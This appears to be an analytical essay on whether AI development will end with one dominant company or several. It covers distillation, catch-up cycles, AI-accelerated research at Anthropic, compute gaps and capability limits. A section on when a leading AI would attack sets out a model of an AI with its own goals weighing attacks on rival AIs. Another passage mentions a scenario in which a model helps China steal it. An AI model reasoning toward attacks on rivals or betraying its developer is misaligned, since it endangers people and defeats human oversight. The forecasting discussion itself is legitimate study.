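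Distillation looked like the most promising way for followers to catch up with less computing power. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to pass many of R1's skills to smaller models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, or perhaps 100 billion tokens by Epoch's estimate. Epoch's writer guessed that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

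Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks but poorly elsewhere. The leading developer can also withhold its best model. A follower probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

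The estimates give a rough idea of how much time a shortage of computing power should cost. At Aschenbrenner's rate of tenfold progress a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be a year behind if it used the same methods. The lag in months is:

lag = 12 × log₁₀(leader's computing power / (follower's computing power × saving))

The lag falls to just over six months if distillation and copying save the follower a factor of three, and to less than three months if they save a factor of six. Open and Chinese models were about four to ten months behind in mid-2026, so a saving of a factor of 1.5 to 5 would be enough to explain their position. The calculation assumes that the leader gets none of these savings.

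DeepSeek's R1 seems to be an exception, because it matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guessed that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. But reasoning was an unusually large improvement in efficiency, and DeepSeek copied it while every company was still learning how to use it. Epoch's writer acknowledged that another breakthrough of that size might let poorer companies compete again.

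Among companies with large budgets, computing power is a poor guide to model quality. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of the five US companies for computing power but first for models, while Meta ranked third for computing power and last for models. The rankings were subjective, and the five companies' computing power probably differed by much less than a factor of ten. A company may need enough computing power to stay near the frontier, but having more than its rivals may not put it in the lead.

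### Gaps that open and close

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains the changing gap between open and closed models as a cycle (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead. The others work out what it did, build the method into their own models and close the gap, and the cycle restarts when someone finds another method.

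Cloutier and colleagues divided the period since 2022 into three eras and chose different benchmarks for each. They then measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1-0528 (an updated R1) | 8.5 |
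| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

They concluded that the time roughly halves with each era, but this depends a lot on the choice of starting model. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, also belongs to the first era, and DeepSeek V3 almost equalled it seven months later, in December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. If the first era's figure were seven months instead of 17, the time would not halve between the first two eras.

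The halving also can't continue for long. Another halving would reduce the shorter of the two latest times to 2.4 months, less than the three months that Epoch's writer allowed for a training run. Followers could take less than three months only if they learned of a method before its release or added it to a model they had already trained.

The evidence is stronger for the general pattern of gaps opening and closing than for the halving. Because of this pattern, a measurement on a single date can mislead. Suppose a new method arrives every 14 months, about the time between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5, and gives the leader a 10-point advantage that followers remove at a steady rate over eight months. The gap is almost nine points after one month, five after four months and zero from the eighth month to the fourteenth. The average over the whole cycle is about three points.

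A forecaster who measured the gap twice early in this cycle would see it closing and might expect developers to become permanently equal, while one who compared the end of one cycle with the start of the next would see the leader pulling ahead. Averages over several years, such as Epoch AI's, depend less on when the measurements are taken.

The cycle describes the top US companies less well. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of the agent era, but GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on their own tests. They still credited Anthropic because its model worked better inside its coding product. So a new era can begin without a measurable gap between the two leaders, even while open models fall behind.

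A developer can match the first model of an era and still be behind the frontier. By the time R1-0528 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis chose, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work.

Release delays also complicate the measured times. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so its lead began about seven months before the public could see it. Cloutier and colleagues put the equivalent delay for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models at 114 days. They concluded that longer safety testing hadn't made open models appear to catch up faster in the latest era.

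### Setbacks that reduced the field

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier in July 2024, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users when they came out in April 2025. Willison complained that even the smaller ones were too big to run on his laptop, and the version Meta had entered on Arena differed from the one it released. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest. Second Thoughts overlooked Llama 3.1 405B when it wrote that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model.

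Chinese companies soon took Meta's place among open models. On 30 December 2025, they had the five highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came sixth. Llama 4 therefore left fewer strong developers in the US, but not in the world as a whole. Meta had money, chips and access to everyone else's papers and still fell behind, so these advantages don't always let a developer catch up.

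In spring 2026, Second Thoughts judged that Meta, xAI and Google, three of the five companies able to pay for frontier models, were getting too little from their spending. It expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep overtaking each other while the rest struggled to catch up. Its evidence against Google included an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, though Second Thoughts warned that the respondents might favour Anthropic.

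By the end of the year, commentators agreed that the leading group was small but disagreed about who belonged to it. In October, Benaich described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck", with the same model score. A week later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, chose Anthropic and Google. He left out OpenAI because Anthropic had just raised $107 billion through its stock market debut and a private share sale, and he thought that OpenAI, with larger losses, would struggle to sell shares at a good price.

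These judgements differ partly because Benaich looked at leaderboards and Pejic at access to capital. Commentary also changed quickly, with Google described as a failure in one account in the spring and as one of only two survivors in another by December.

### Other reasons forecasts might have changed

Some of the revisions may have had little to do with these events. For example, a forecaster who starts to expect AGI sooner should give more weight to today's close race, because the industry has less time to change before AGI arrives. But this doesn't fit the AI Futures Project, which continued to view the race as closer than expected while its forecasters' AGI timelines moved in both directions.

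A slower expected takeoff is a more plausible explanation for forecasts of who ends up in control. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considered several powerful AIs more likely than one. His reasons included the narrow gaps between competitors, but also limits on how fast AI can improve itself, such as the physical difficulty of expanding hardware. If ability doubles at a steady rate, these two considerations combine in a simple way:

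leader's advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the follower is 12 months behind the leader and capability doubles every six months, the leader is four times as capable. Cutting the lag to two months reduces this to about 1.3 times. A forecaster who had always expected a two-month lag could make the same revision by changing the doubling time from one month to six. The forecaster who cut the lag would have learned from events in the industry, but the one who changed the doubling time might have been persuaded by a theoretical argument that Hanson or Christiano had made before ChatGPT existed.

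Takeoff speed can't fully explain the forecasts, because it doesn't affect how far apart companies are today. The AI Futures Project was judging the current lead, and Altman was talking about OpenAI's next models.

The forecasters have also changed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about who might control the world after superintelligence. Much of the commentary since 2022 comes from software developers, investors and journalists, who mostly want to know which company has the best product. As they joined the discussion, talk of several leaders became more common, even if nobody from the earlier debate had changed their mind. Turnover among forecasters on Metaculus could similarly shift its forecasts without anyone changing their mind.

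A 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, written two years after the essay, marks his forecast that open models would fade as wrong and cites DeepSeek as a reason. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly thought the closed companies had an advantage. The scorecard's writer replied that the verdict would go back to "open", meaning undecided, if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Both the verdict and the condition for changing it are the critic's, so neither is evidence that Aschenbrenner has changed his view.

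## Arguments that the leader will pull away again

Followers have kept up so far by copying methods, hiring researchers and buying chips. Some forecasters expect this to stop working once AI does most AI research, because the company with the best AI will then also be the fastest at improving it.

### A one-month lag at higher speeds

If a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly one month later, it stays one month behind however fast the two of them go. But at an AI R&D multiplier of 10, the leader does as much research in that month as it once did in ten. If half of ordinary progress comes from growth in computing power, and that growth doesn't speed up, the leader's overall advantage equals 5.5 months of progress at the old rate.

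| Multiplier | Research done in one month (months at the old speed) | Overall progress in one month (months at the old rate) | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 30 |

The last column uses the recent trend of 14 points a year as the old rate. At a multiplier of 10, a developer one month behind would trail by about as many points as xAI trailed Anthropic in August 2026, when xAI was five or six months behind.

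This advantage shrinks again when progress slows, because the follower reaches the same level a month later. In the same way, the two cars in Kokotajlo's correction of his 2019 essay would get closer together if the front one braked. The leader therefore gains lasting power only if it uses the month to do something the follower can't undo, or if the lag grows.

The lead grows if the follower gets a smaller speed-up. Suppose the leader now does research 10 times as fast as before and is ahead by ten months of research at the old speed. A follower with the same speed-up would need one month to reach the leader's present position, while a follower working at 5 times the old speed would need two. After three months, the slower follower would be 25 months of old-speed research behind and would need five months to reach the position the leader held by then. But if leaks and published papers gave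 it another five months' worth of research every month, it wouldn't fall any further behind.

### What a private model is worth

Rivals can often pay to use the leader's public models. Second Thoughts wrote that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and that several had reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch. The leader's extra speed therefore comes mainly from models it hasn't released. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos for their research, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity.

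In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much a better model helps. They randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

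Research also needs computing power for experiments, so the gain in progress is smaller than the gain in working time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same chips, 1.8 times as much labour produces about 1.4 times as much software progress and about 1.2 times as much AI progress overall. A rival that had to keep using the older model would fall a little over two months further behind in a year.

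That would matter in a race as close as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is far from a runaway lead. The estimate comes from a pilot with one clearly scored task, and most research is harder to score. The two models are also from different generations, so the usual difference between a company's private model and its rivals' best is probably smaller. But the test measured people working with a model, and a company with thousands of unreleased agents working on their own might gain much more.

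### Revenue, leaks and diminishing returns

Success can also pay for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes a cycle in which a company spends revenue on computing power, which helps it keep growing. He found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

Later figures show both the strength of this cycle and its limits. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the company has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion. But Anthropic's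 growth had slowed to 47% in the quarter, a pace of less than fivefold a year, and it made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Some of the leader's extra revenue goes to the sellers when several rich companies bid for the same chips.

Leaks help followers keep up, so the leader might pull away if leaks became rarer. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced human researchers, because no person would know the important secrets. The commenter also expected a country that was further ahead to be much harder to hack. OpenAI and Anthropic still employ many people who know their methods, so this effect would help a leader only late in takeoff. The argument also assumes that the leader's AIs are loyal, but in Veld's scenario OpenBrain's own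 model helps China steal it.

Diminishing returns help followers more reliably. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, a company that keeps doing twice as much research as its rival stays only one improvement ahead. The lead compounds only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra research the next one takes.

The need for experiments slows a leader that has better AI researchers but no more chips than its rivals. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour gives only about 3.5 times as much software progress if the number of chips stays the same. But this limit doesn't help a follower with few chips, which can't run enough experiments or many AI researchers.

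### How far an intelligence explosion could go

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated whether such a feedback loop would speed up or die out. Its March 2025 paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats improving AI software, improving chip technology and building more chip factories as separate feedback loops. The first explosion in the table needs only the software loop, and each one after it adds another.

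| Explosion | Work that AI takes over | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing power | Likely distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 50% | 10¹² times | Possibly one country or company |
| AI technology | AI and chip research | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times | Spread over the US and its chip-making allies |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus the physical work of making chips | About 90% | 10²³ times | Spread over many countries |

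Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra chips. The probabilities and limits are very rough guesses, as Forethought acknowledged.

A software intelligence explosion is the type most likely to produce a single winner, but also the least likely to happen by itself. It needs only existing chips, so whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms can go through it alone. An explosion that also involves chip technology depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could demand something in return. A full-stack explosion needs mines, power stations and construction, and might favour China and the Gulf states because they can build quickly.

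The length of a software explosion matters as much as its speed. Effective computing power had recently been growing about tenfold a year. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, which equals three years of ordinary progress. A follower one month behind would therefore never be more than three years of ordinary progress behind, and would catch up soon after the leader slowed. Forethought also thought progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast. At that speed, a one-month lead would equal more than eight years of ordinary progress, and the leader might still have room to continue.

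Forethought considered a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely because training a new AI model takes about three months and chips are limited. Even with aggressive assumptions, one model of takeoff had it lasting months. This removes the easiest route to a single winner in Bostrom's argument, but the leader could still become the single winner if its advantage grows over several months.

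### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that economies growing at the same steady rate stay in proportion. Growth might instead keep accelerating after AGI, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. A simple equation for this is:

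Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Larger economies grow faster, and the largest heads towards infinite size at a definite date. No real economy could do that, but the equation shows which way the shares would move. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the larger one's share rises like this:

| Part of the time to that date that has passed | Larger bloc's share |
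|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 98% |

The same mathematics works against a country that starts with less than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought argued that the US lead in AI might lift the country above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. Multiplying a quarter by eight would exceed 100%, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%.

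The leading country would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought was least certain about this part. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. Their AIs might, for example, direct German workers to build new kinds of robot in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. This would be harder to prevent if several AI companies were competing, because each would lose business by holding back. Forethought concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thought this was most likely to happen through an alliance led by the United States that widened today's chip controls.

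An appendix called it less likely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do the same. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about 0.06% of world output. If it grew tenfold a year, it would equal half of today's world output in about three years, or in a little over four at the slower pace of the third quarter. Revenue isn't the same as output, and no company that size has sustained anything like that growth. But a company doesn't need to start as a large part of the economy if it grows fast enough and nobody interferes.

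Governments would probably interfere, and other countries that still have something the leader needs might too. Davidson writes in *Tom Davidson's Shortform* that superintelligence could leave the US producing 99% of world output. He advises countries such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan to use the leverage they have because the US needs their help to beat China. That works only while the race between the US and China is close, and he thinks it is unclear which will develop superintelligence first.

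### When a leading AI would attack

The possibility of attack matters more if AIs pursue their own goals, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume. In their basic model, the leader wins if it can attack in less time than the lag plus the follower's defence time. They calculate that someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the chance falls to 0.3%.

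That low figure assumes a standard deviation of only three days for both lag and attack time. Raising both standard deviations to ten days increases the chance of a single winner to about 20%. Keeping them at three days but doubling the average lag to 30 days increases it to about 75%. Nobody knows these times to within a few days, so the model can't yet support a confident forecast in either direction.

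An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. If it compares expected values, it attacks only when its chance of success is higher than this:

(value of not attacking − value of a failed attack) / (value of a successful attack − value of a failed attack)

Suppose a successful attack on its rival is worth 100 to the leading AI, leaving the rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 20. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 50%. If failure were no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

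More rivals make an attack less attractive. Under these values, an AI with an 80% chance of beating a single rival would attack. If it had to beat four such rivals and the chances were independent, its chance of success would be 41% and it would not attack. Each rival is also a possible attacker, which makes defence more valuable.

Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. An AI that might be second risks being attacked by the real leader while preparing its own attack. Keeping models private could therefore both lengthen a lead and make the leader less sure that it has one. This counts in favour of a close race if the AIs are as cautious as the model assumes.

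### Anthropic's research in 2026

Until recently there was little evidence that AI was speeding up AI research enough for the leader to pull away. METR published stronger evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

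The central measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, gave a speed-up of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

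Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows useful things its rivals don't, and a growing lead would require such knowledge.

Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power hadn't sped up. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so she put the necessary increase at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of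 about twelvefold.

Other estimates of the effect on labour are less dramatic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed. His estimate for the spring is compatible with a tenfold effect in the autumn but doesn't confirm it.

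Tadepalli accepted the acceleration but questioned its cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Once he counted this extra power separately, AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50%. Rivals could match the part due to AI by building similar models, but they would need more chips to match the rest.

The speed-up has also caught up with the pace in *AI 2027*. In February the *AI 2027* team thought the real speed-up was behind the scenario's schedule. Software progress at two to three times the old rate would be close to the multiplier of 3 that OpenBrain reaches in the scenario in January 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario. He noted that METR had seen no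 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

None of this directly measures a lead, because METR studied only one company. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The drop might mean Anthropic had accelerated more than the rest, but METR offered two more mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

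Public scores provide a rough check. In late February 2026, Anthropic's best public model was about one ECI point behind OpenAI's, and in mid-August it was 0.8 points ahead. If OpenAI had advanced at the frontier's long-run pace of 15 points a year and Anthropic at 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic would have gained more than six points on OpenAI in that time. It gained about two, which is within the margin of error. OpenAI therefore probably sped up too, unless most of Anthropic's extra progress went into models it hadn't released.

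Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

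Cotra thought the observed progress was already enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two positions differ by a few months, and both imply that Anthropic's research will go faster in 2027, but they also allow for OpenAI's research to go faster.

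### Who has the computing power

If AI does the research, a company's chips determine both how many researchers it has and how many experiments they can run. Chips are distributed very unequally between countries. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

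By Greenblatt's formula, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power but the same amount of labour would make software progress about 30% as fast as the leader. If AIs running on the developer's own chips did this labour, the figure could fall towards 7%. This is the best argument that Chinese companies will fall behind even though they have kept up so far. But the estimate compares two sites, not two companies or countries, and a developer can spread its research over several data centres.

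American companies are closer together, and the ones with the most chips don't have the best models. According to Second Thoughts, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity in spring 2026 as Microsoft and Amazon combined. By one estimate, OpenAI had contracted for about twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had the largest single site, but xAI's models trailed the leaders'.

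Owners also rent out chips. Anthropic can train on machines that belong to Google, Amazon or SpaceX, so its position depends on its contracts as well as on what it owns. If a company pulled far ahead, its suppliers might be less willing to renew those contracts, particularly if they build rival models. Or they might prefer the rental income, as xAI apparently did when it rented out Colossus 1.

### Two companies in front

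Second Thoughts argued in the spring that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading, and that this had little to do with AI improving itself. Early success had brought them investors, customers and talented staff, who brought more success. Automated research would now add to their advantage, because both companies could use their best coding agents before anyone else. It forecast that at least one of them would stay in the lead for the next few years.

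The later evidence fits this fairly well at the top, where only OpenAI has stayed close to Anthropic. But Google has the chips and income to keep trying to catch up for years.

Second Thoughts was too dismissive of China. It left Chinese companies out because they were "simply too far behind", perhaps by eight months, and might be falling further back. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then came within about five months of the leading models on Epoch's index, though the gap on private tests may still be about eight months.

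A stable pair of leaders would be hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the compounding argument. If better AI quickly turned a small lead into a large one, it should separate OpenAI from Anthropic just as it separates both from everyone else, but the two have changed places several times since late 2025. Compounding may have been too weak until now, or the two companies may be accelerating together, in which case the industry could narrow to two companies rather than one.

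### Limits on capability

An agreement to slow down could also keep rivals level. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

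Suppose developers that reach a certain limit must stop until they have demonstrated safeguards, which takes six months. If the leader reaches the limit in January and a follower reaches it in June, the two are level until the leader continues in July. If the follower has to do its own six months of safety work, it can't continue until December, and its lag is five months again. If the leader shares its safeguards, both can continue in July. Limits alone would therefore close the gap only temporarily, and shared safety research would do more to keep companies level.

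In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. In his view, using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without making it much better at predicting text. If he is right, a company could stay within the limit and still pull ahead.

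The leader also gives up more under a limit than a follower does, so companies are more likely to accept one while they are nearly level. That makes the close race of 2026 a good time for an agreement, but if only OpenAI and Anthropic joined, Google and the Chinese companies could catch up, and either member might then want to leave.

### The close race as evidence

People who think today's race makes a single winner less likely can point to how often followers have caught up since GPT-4. Companies that are two months apart will probably automate their research at about the same time, so each will get its own speed-up before the other can use its advantage. Several strong companies can also watch one another, appeal to governments and buy chips more effectively than a distant follower could. The first year of measurable acceleration at Anthropic hasn't produced a clear gap in public scores.

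On the opposite view, the close race before late 2025 couldn't have shown what happens when AI does most of the research, because AI contributed little to research in those years. A follower only one or two months behind could also still lose by any of the routes to a single winner in the formal models, if attacks are fast, the leader keeps its best models private, or a government chooses a favourite. And the better AI gets at research, the less a follower gains from hiring the leader's staff.

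How far a forecaster should change their mind depends on which of these routes they had expected. For example, a forecaster might start with a 50% chance of a unipolar outcome, and think a close race in 2026 was 80% likely if the outcome will be multipolar. If they expected a single winner to be well ahead by now, they might have thought a close race was only 20% likely in the unipolar case, and should lower their forecast of a unipolar outcome to 20%. If they expected the winner to emerge only after AI took over the research, they might have thought a close race was 60% likely in the unipolar case, and should lower their forecast only to 43%.

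Most current arguments for a single winner are of the later kind, so the evidence better supports the smaller revision. The 2026 comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI deserves more weight than comparisons from earlier years, because AI was speeding up research by then. But if AI made research two or three times faster, a one-month lag would equal only about two months of ordinary progress, and a gap that small would be hard to detect.
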